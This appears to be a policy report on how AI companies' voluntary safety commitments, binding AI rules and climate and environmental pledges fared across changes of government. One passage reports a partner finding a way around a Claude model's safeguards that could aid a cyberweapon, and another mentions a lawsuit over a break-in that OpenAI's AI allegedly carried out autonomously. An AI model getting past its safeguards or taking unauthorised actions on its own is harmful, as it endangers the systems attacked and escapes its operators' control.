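The table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic and how long after Trump took office each one came. The last column is a judgement about which cause best explains each change.

| Change | Time since inauguration | Company's reason | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often (October 2024) | Three months before | Short intervals led to rushed tests | Experience with testing |
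| OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival does (April 2025) | 3 months | Shifts among frontier developers | Competition |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard (May 2025) | 4 months | Insider theft matters little to the relevant dangers | Cost of a standard about to take effect |
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause (February 2026) | 13 months | Ambiguous tests, politics, safeguards too hard to achieve alone | Competition, with politics contributing |
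| OpenAI adds a separate governance policy (May 2026) | 16 months | Californian and European requirements | New law |
| OpenAI slows training (August 2026) | 19 months | A break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Evidence about models |
| Anthropic delays training (November 2026) | 22 months | Time to improve security and alignment | Evidence about models, perhaps criticism |

The change of government does not explain most of these decisions well. Anthropic began loosening its testing rules under Biden. Trump was in office both when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and when both companies slowed down later that year. Politics is hardest to rule out for April 2025, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, which makes the effects of competition and politics difficult to separate.

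Anthropic's rewrite is the only one of these changes for which the company gave politics as a reason. Its policy had depended on a guess that governments would eventually require safeguards that were too expensive for one company to adopt alone. When Washington turned against regulation, that plan made less sense. An election can weaken a promise this way without anyone in the new administration having to ask the company to change it. But Congress hadn't passed a law requiring such safeguards under Biden either, and it is far from clear that it would have by 2026 under a Democratic president. Without such a law, competition would have put much the same pressure on the company.

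Law seems to have had the opposite effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for its wider promises. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Each company therefore has one document it can rewrite when it likes and another that has to satisfy a law. In an international scientific report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated their safety policies in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, they write, but a few jurisdictions have started to make some of them compulsory.

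Evidence about models best explains the decisions to slow down, but evidence that a model is approaching a threshold can give a company a reason to reconsider the threshold as well as a reason to add safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the existing threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced its safety policy.

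### The argument over revision

OpenAI and Anthropic both call their policies living documents, and there is a good case for revising them. When Anthropic wrote its first version, language models were mostly chat programs. By 2026 they could run code, use computers and work for long periods unsupervised, and a fixed list of tests from 2023 would have missed many of the dangers. Anthropic also argues that it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been less honest.

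Anthropic defends dropping its promise to pause on different grounds. It argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This could be true, but it was also foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and any company could use the same argument to justify continuing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry had to slow down and that legislation should set speed limits.

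Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and that a company that can rewrite the promise at that point hasn't made one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now trust no AI company's safety promises. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic's own account gives the critics some support, since the company chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and so before the strictest promises would have applied.

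The critics' case is stronger for some revisions than for others. Changing how often to test a model, or which test to use, can improve a policy, but changing what happens when the model fails removes the reason for having a threshold. By that standard, most of Anthropic's 2024 changes were routine, while its February 2026 rewrite withdrew a promise. OpenAI's clause about rivals falls in between because it kept the consequence but added a way to avoid it.

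Better procedures could let companies revise their policies without giving them sole control over the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice or get an outsider's consent. A required waiting period, or outside approval for any change that weakens a promise to stop, would still let a company replace an obsolete test. The Seoul commitments included neither safeguard, and the governments that announced them did not ask for either.

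## How binding AI rules fared over the same years

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. Governments also made binding AI rules in 2023 and 2024, but these did not always last longer. The main American one ended before most of the voluntary promises made around the same time.

### The compulsory order went first

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans, cybersecurity and red-teaming results, according to SC Media. They had to share their test results before releasing a model to the public, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, slightly more than the largest models of the time had used. Its legal basis was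 the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it didn't finish the rule before Trump took office.

Trump ended all this within hours of his inauguration by revoking the AI order. It was item (ggg), the 59th entry, in a long list of revocations, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The companies' 2023 pledges and the 2024 testing memoranda stayed in place.

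The order bound companies, but the next president could revoke it. Trump could not revoke the pledges, because the companies had made them. He could have closed the testing institute, but that would have taken a second decision. In January 2025 The Conference Board, a business research group, thought the institute's future unclear but noted that it had a separate legal foundation from the order.

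Legal force also made the order a better political target. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump counted the reporting requirement among his predecessor's most "radical practices". Companies complain about mandatory duties, and a candidate can promise to remove them. Hardly anyone campaigned against the two memoranda, which both companies had signed willingly.

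The revocation still reduced the number of companies covered. The order had applied to every developer above the threshold, while the memoranda, which outlasted it, applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not announce testing agreements with the government until May 2026, so for almost sixteen months no public federal commitment required or even invited them to share test results before a release.

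### State laws and the attempts to override them

A statute is harder to undo, and the first American ones on frontier AI came from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of them must:

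- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Under the law, companies write their own safety frameworks, much as they did after the Seoul summit, rather than meet a set standard for how safe a model must be. The law makes it illegal to ignore the framework or to mislead people about following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company of this size.

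New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and takes effect in January 2027.

These laws protect less of the voluntary commitments than they seem to. A company in California may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul text already allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their compliance documents separate from their more ambitious safety policies. Eight weeks after the Californian law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law does ensure that a company has a framework and that someone outside the company can punish it for ignoring the version in force. The four companies that signed at Seoul and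 never published a policy would have had to publish one if they had been large enough for the law to cover them.

Republicans in Washington tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money.

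None of this had removed the Californian law by September 2026. Duball reports that people suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face were then citing it to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Trump could cancel a federal reporting duty with one signature, but he had spent most of a year trying to cancel a state one without success. The state law was protected because a different government had passed it, one that his party did not control. California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, will need the legislature's agreement to repeal the law. Enforcement is less secure, because an attorney general can choose not to bring cases.

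### The European Union's code and its delays

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most extensive binding AI law of this period. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it could not do so until August 2026.

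The Act is vague about how to meet those duties, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which came out in July 2025, about two months late. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Its safety chapter requires a written risk framework, a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and prompt reports of serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

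Because the Act is binding, Meta still has to persuade the Commission in some other way that it complies, despite its refusal. A company that declines a voluntary American pledge has no further obligation.

But the EU loosened the Act before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The official reasons were that technical standards were not ready and that European companies needed lighter burdens. American pressure probably mattered too, although companies and several European governments had been asking for a delay for their own reasons.

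A change of government does not explain the postponement, because Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when the EU adopted the Act and when her officials proposed to postpone parts of it. The episode is better evidence of how quickly and how far binding rules can be loosened. Loosening the Act took about six months of public negotiation, which gave opponents a chance to object, whereas Google DeepMind or Anthropic can rewrite a safety policy in a day. The postponement did not cover the duties on frontier models.

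### When a broken promise is deception

American law already has one way to enforce a voluntary pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under a 1914 statute that gained its consumer-protection wording in 1938. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead them.

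The FTC has used this power mostly on privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about who could see users' information. No law had required Facebook to make those promises. The company settled and accepted a 20-year order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The first breach usually leads to an order, and large penalties come only if the company breaks the order.

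This would work better for some AI safety promises than for others. "We test every major model for biological risks before release" is a factual claim, and a company that skipped the tests would be legally exposed, while "We intend to invest in safety" is too vague to be false. The promise also has to matter to the consumer. A hospital choosing an AI system might well rely on a claim about its security, but it is harder to show that an ordinary subscriber chose a chatbot because of a threshold for automated research.

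A more basic limit is that deception law doesn't punish a company for openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, because the company is no longer making the claim. The FTC could pursue a company that kept advertising a pledge after abandoning it. This gives companies a reason to announce when they drop a pledge, which helps outsiders keep track, but also a reason to promise less.

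The Federal Trade Commission's willingness to use its enforcement power depends on who runs it. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December, the remaining Republicans cited the president's AI Action Plan in setting aside a Biden-era order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate fake customer reviews. An investigation of the leading AI companies looked unlikely.

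The FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that this was the day after Trump and the companies signed their self-regulation accord. By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency would need the marketing materials to compare a company's claims with its conduct.

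On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but named none of them. The agency was still gathering evidence and had not said publicly which promises, if any, it thought the companies had broken. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

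### Export controls on two models

The strongest use of legal force in these years came from an administration that had promised not to license AI. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

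The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

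Anthropic had also taken part in voluntary testing, but this did not protect it from compulsion. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

The legal basis was partly weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item and takes effect without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and an export regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second an odd choice, because that regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, while the ban covered foreigners from every country.

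A deeper problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A foreign user gets answers to questions but never receives the model's weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it. He still considers the government's theory plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology.

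Another binding measure that did not survive the change of president was a Biden administration rule that would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, but the rule would have been useful to the department a year later.

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued over the ban. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, after they had been in place for 18 days, so a court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

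### Is voluntary testing now a licence?

On 26 June, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step". The administration approved a broad release on about 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events changed what "voluntary" means. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but once Commerce had shown that it could take a product off the market in an evening, any request to delay a release carried a threat. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view by June, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the scheme an involuntary preapproval regime. Lawyers at HSF Kramer (2026) also thought the real question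 for the industry was how voluntary the review could be after the controls on Anthropic.

The argument is convincing about pressure but weaker about licensing. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal, and a company that meets the criteria can expect to get one. The framework was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish even which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. It also suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model did. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If the feud did matter more, companies learned from the episode to stay on good terms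 with the president rather than to submit their models for testing.

The threat could make voluntary testing either more or less durable. It gives companies a stronger reason to keep cooperating, perhaps stronger than reputation ever did. But it depends on an official's readiness to use a doubtful legal power, and such discretion is the part of a policy that changes most easily when the official leaves. The next president will inherit the export statute and may not want to use it this way, or may want to use it against different companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as a continuation of Trump's preference for broad executive discretion.

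Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review.

### The federal bills of December 2026

Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed this to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation.

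The proposals still got stronger. In July a group led by the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have made several voluntary practices compulsory for the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the requirements as reports on each model, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Democrat Lori Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

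*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The middle column below lists the voluntary practice that each bill most resembles.

| Bill | Voluntary practice it would codify | What would become compulsory |
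|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Testing agreements with the US testing centre, and companies' promises to slow down | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the centre requires them |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The early government review of new models, and the outside audits in the September accord | Approval before release, with independent bodies checking models |
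| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | The outside audits in the September accord | Evaluation by independent bodies, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing the promise Anthropic dropped, because a limit on every developer would remove the company's objection to stopping alone. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which no voluntary commitment has included. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

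None of the bills is likely to pass soon. Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once. If Trump signed it in July 2027, its main duties would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president would appoint the commerce secretary who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. A president hostile to the law couldn't revoke it on the first day, the way Trump revoked Biden's order, but could appoint a secretary who never blocks a model.

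## Environmental agreements and voluntary programmes across changes of government

American climate promises have been through six changes of party in the White House since 1992, when George H. W. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, while promises about AI have been through only one. Some of the climate promises have ended, restarted and ended again. Over the same period, American companies joined many voluntary programmes to reduce pollution or save energy, and researchers have measured the effects of several of these using data from before and after companies joined.

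### A binding treaty with non-binding targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but its national targets for greenhouse gas emissions aren't binding. Each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Under Article 4, a country "shall" prepare and submit successive targets, but it only "intends to achieve" them. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* (Lawrence and Wong, 2017) calls this "treaty soft law". A country breaches the treaty if it never submits a target, but not if it misses one.

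American politics largely explains the form of the Paris Agreement. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2015, so Barack Obama's negotiators would accept only an agreement he could join without a Senate vote. In the last hours of the Paris talks, they noticed that the draft had "shall" where they expected "should" in the clause on rich countries' economy-wide targets. The French hosts changed the word and called "shall" a typing error.

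The lawyer Daniel Bodansky weighed this choice just before the deal, in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015). Like the soft-law theorists, he expected binding force to improve compliance but thought it might discourage countries from joining or promising much. He considered it nearly impossible to measure which effect is larger. His main example of a non-binding success is the 1975 Helsinki declaration, whose regular review conferences drew attention to human rights in the Soviet bloc and gave campaigners there something to organize around.

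### Two exits and one return

| President | Membership of Paris | Target | Money for the Green Climate Fund | Reporting to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined in 2016 | 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025 | Pledged $3 billion, paid $1 billion | Regular |
| Trump, first term | Left on 4 November 2020 | Dropped in June 2017 | Withheld the other $2 billion | Annual emissions data, but broader reports late |
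| Biden | Rejoined in February 2021 | 50–52% by 2030, then 61–66% by 2035 | Paid $1 billion, pledged $3 billion more | Filed the late reports |
| Trump, second term | Left on 27 January 2026 | Dropped | Cancelled $4 billion in pledges and gave up the board seat | No emissions report in 2025 |

The Paris Agreement's exit clause bars a country from giving notice in its first three years as a party and then makes it wait another year to leave. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden began rejoining as soon as he took office, so the United States was out for 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the clause "essentially muted" the withdrawal's real impact.

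This is true of membership, but not of what the United States did. In his 2017 announcement, Trump said the country would immediately stop working towards Obama's target and paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. The United States remained in the agreement for 41 months after its president had publicly abandoned the agreement's central promise.

The clause gave much less protection the second time. The three-year bar had expired in early 2024, so the notice Trump gave in January 2025 took effect a year later, with three years of his term left. Lawrence and Wong write that the negotiators had tried to "Trump proof" the agreement with this clause. That seems doubtful, because the 1992 convention has practically the same clause. The wording appears in the United Nations' notices of American withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025) for Paris and *United States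 of America* (2026) for the convention. A waiting period can protect a commitment from a hostile president only if an election comes before the wait ends.

The second notice began a more serious exit, from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The convention is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement and separately requires its members to report emissions. The Senate approved it unanimously in 1992. Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave and gave formal notice on 27 February, so membership ends on 27 February 2027. No other country had ever announced that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

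Several experts told Carbon Brief that the exit would make little practical difference, because the government had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual climate summit and breached the treaty by filing no emissions report. It also stopped contributing to the secretariat's core budget, of which it normally pays about 22%. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall. Legal force therefore did little to make the government keep its promises, since the administration ignored the binding reporting duty for about a year before giving notice.

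Scientific work has held up better. The US government stopped attending meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and nominated no authors for its next assessment. But American scientists found other ways to be nominated, and 55 of the authors work at American institutions. A group of universities is raising money for their travel. Technical cooperation can evidently continue without a government's participation when the experts don't work for it. Staff at a national AI testing institute can't carry on this way, because they work for the government and often need its access to companies' models.

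Leaving the convention may also make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. Sue Biniaz, who helped design the agreement as an American official, finds it persuasive that the Senate's 1992 consent still counts. If it does, the United States could be back in the convention 90 days after applying. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks that rejoining would need a new Senate vote and that there is therefore "no way back now". No court has ruled on whether a new vote is needed.

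Some Democrats are already planning a return to the Paris Agreement. At the COP31 summit in Türkiye in November 2026, one member of an 18-person House delegation predicted that the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to lead on climate again, and acknowledged that other countries' trust had suffered, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, Nevitt (2026) expected people to judge the summit mainly by who took over the leadership role the United States had left.

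The UN's 2026 assessment gives some idea of the effect of the second American exit. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports its estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if the remaining pledges were kept. That is 0.3°C more than the previous year's estimate, and about half the increase comes from removing the American pledge. But this calculation assumes that the United States would have kept Biden's promise, which was far from certain. The estimated effect of actual policy is more modest: recent American changes will add 0.9 gigatons of emissions by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. American emissions should still fall, but more slowly than they would have without those changes.

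### Kyoto, where the targets were binding

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, set binding emissions targets for developed countries, averaging 5% below 1990 levels, and none for developing countries such as China and India. That summer the Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any such deal. Bill Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and in March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it as against the country's "economic best interest" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*). The binding targets had kept the United States from ratifying the protocol, so they did not constrain Bush.

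Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol under a Liberal government in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels. The Conservatives took office in February 2006, dismissed the target as unachievable and announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the five-year period in which Canada was supposed to meet the target. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said complying would have cost C$14 billion.

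The election was not the only cause. Canadian emissions were already about a quarter above their 1990 level in 2005, the Liberals' last full year in power. Political scientist Joshua Busby's *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition* (Duck of Minerva, 2015) also points to the absence of the United States, which made expensive commitments hard to sustain in Canada and Japan. An American change of government probably weakened a Canadian promise, just as a later one seems to have influenced the name of Britain's AI institute.

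Codification didn't save the Canadian target either. In 2007 the opposition parties, which together outnumbered the Conservatives, passed a law requiring the government to plan for meeting it. A court held that judges could not enforce the law, and the Conservatives repealed it in 2012, after winning a majority. Australia's Labor government legislated a carbon price in 2011, and it took effect in 2012. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition repealed it in 2014, the year after winning an election. In parliamentary systems like these, a government with a majority can usually repeal a predecessor's statute, so codification offers less protection than it does in the United States.

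Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets for 2008 to 2012. Nine of them emitted more than they had promised and made up the difference with emission credits from abroad. Much of the overall success came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990, before the targets were negotiated. Compliance was also perfect partly because the sample didn't include the United States and Canada, the two countries most likely to fail.

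Whether an agreement was binding also seems to have affected how governments left it. Canada had a reason to withdraw formally from the Kyoto Protocol, because staying in would have put it in breach. A government that dislikes its Paris target can miss it without breaching the agreement. Trump therefore did not need to withdraw to escape the US target, and his two formal exits are better explained as a message to voters.

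### How often countries keep their climate pledges

Most Paris targets are for 2030 or later, so researchers mostly rely on projections. In *Are the G20 Economies Making Enough Progress to Meet Their NDC Targets?*, den Elzen and colleagues (2019) compared the G20 economies' targets with their projected emissions under existing policies. China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Russia and Turkey were on course to meet their targets. Russia's and Turkey's targets were so loose that their emissions could rise well above the projected path and still meet them. This illustrates Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection, since some of the pledges most likely to be kept required no change.

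The situation had not improved much by 2025. According to the UN's annual assessment, NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the G20 members together were not on track to meet their 2030 targets. Those targets were also too weak to meet the agreement's temperature goals.

A country can meet a non-binding target even after a new government has rejected the policy behind it. In 2009 and 2010 Obama made a non-binding pledge that US emissions in 2020 would be about 17% below their 2005 level. In 2019, under a Republican president who had rejected the whole policy, they were only 13% below. The United States met the target in 2020, with emissions about 21% below, mainly because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy. Obama's next target, for 2025, seems to have fared worse. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* puts the reduction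 so far at only 17%, against the promised 26–28%.

In *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed more than 800 climate diplomats and scientists about which pledges were credible. The experts mostly judged the boldest pledges to be the most credible. They rated Europe's pledges as both ambitious and likely to be kept, while the United States ranked near the bottom for credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions was the best predictor of its credibility score.

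The experts surveyed may simply trust governments they admire. But later events have supported their doubts about the United States. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, soon after the survey, and a new Congress cut them back in 2025. In early 2015, Busby hoped that a successful agreement in Paris would make it harder for Obama's successor to withdraw. It didn't, which Busby's more general point explains, since states keep these commitments when the ruling parties and a domestic consensus support them.

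For AI, this suggests looking first at which countries signed a commitment, and then at what it says. The same voluntary testing promise is probably worth more from a country whose main parties agree about testing than from one where each new government reverses the last one's policies.

### Energy Star and the attempt to end it

Voluntary government programmes for companies resemble the AI pledges more than climate treaties do. The best known is Energy Star, which lets manufacturers put a blue label on products that meet an efficiency standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 under general powers in the Clean Air Act. No statute named it until 2005, when Congress made the EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) jointly responsible for it. The programme had already survived two changes of the party in the White House, in 1993 and 2001, so the 2005 law can't explain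 why it lasted until then.

At first, manufacturers certified their own products for the Energy Star label. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, obtained the label for 15 of 20 invented products it submitted, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The EPA then required tests by approved laboratories and outside certification. The scandal could have given a hostile government an excuse to close the programme. The stricter checks probably helped it survive, because the label is useful to companies only if buyers trust it.

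Trump tried to end Energy Star's funding in his first term, but Congress refused. His administration tried again in May 2025. Managers told staff at a meeting that the programme would be "de-prioritized and eliminated", according to *E.P.A. Plans to Shut Down the Energy Star Program* (Friedman and Elliott, 2025). *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades* (CBS News) reports that a chart from the meeting marked it for closure.

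The programme had allies on the president's side of politics. The US Chamber of Commerce and other large trade associations had written to the EPA in March asking it to continue the programme, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Shaheen (2025), senators also objected to any closure without the approval of Congress. Congress then required the EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star in the 2026 financial year. A coalition letter published by ASHRAE (2026), an engineering society, described this amount as roughly level with recent years but significantly lower than a decade earlier.

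The administration moved the programme instead of closing it. Under EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), the DOE took the lead on 3 March 2026. The memorandum says it is not "a binding document", runs for ten years and allows either agency to leave with 365 days' notice. The 2005 law protects the programme but leaves the agencies to divide the work by agreement, so a non-binding text can settle who runs it. The transfer should be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026).

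Energy Star's text has therefore survived, and a body is still responsible for the programme, though a different one. Its work has continued less fully. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reports that staff cuts slowed the certification of new products. The agencies' own transition plan, cited in Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*, records that the EPA had not been updating product specifications, although the law requires the agencies to update them regularly. A statute and a guaranteed budget kept the programme open but did not make an unwilling agency carry out all of its work.

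In *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, Freedman (2026) reports some optimism about the DOE taking charge of Energy Star, because it already runs a successful partnership on efficient buildings. The EPA, which planned to close Energy Star, will at least no longer be in charge of it.

### Whether voluntary programmes change what companies do

A programme can survive for decades without achieving much. Reott (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads*, says that Energy Star saves Americans $40 billion a year on a budget of about $30 million. But such estimates depend heavily on what people would have bought without the label, and some would have chosen efficient products anyway.

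Researchers have better data on toxic chemicals. Since the late 1980s, a federal law has made factories report how much of each listed chemical they release, so researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that did not.

The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It began in 1991 under George H. W. Bush, continued under Clinton and reached its final goal a year early. About 1,300 companies took part. The EPA considered the programme a great success, but some of the reduction since 1988 had happened before any company joined.

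Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 chemical companies. Heavy polluters were more likely to join and also had more to cut, so Khanna and Damon adjusted their comparison for each company's estimated likelihood of joining. They concluded that joining reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. Joining also lowered participants' returns in the short run, which suggests that the promise cost them money.

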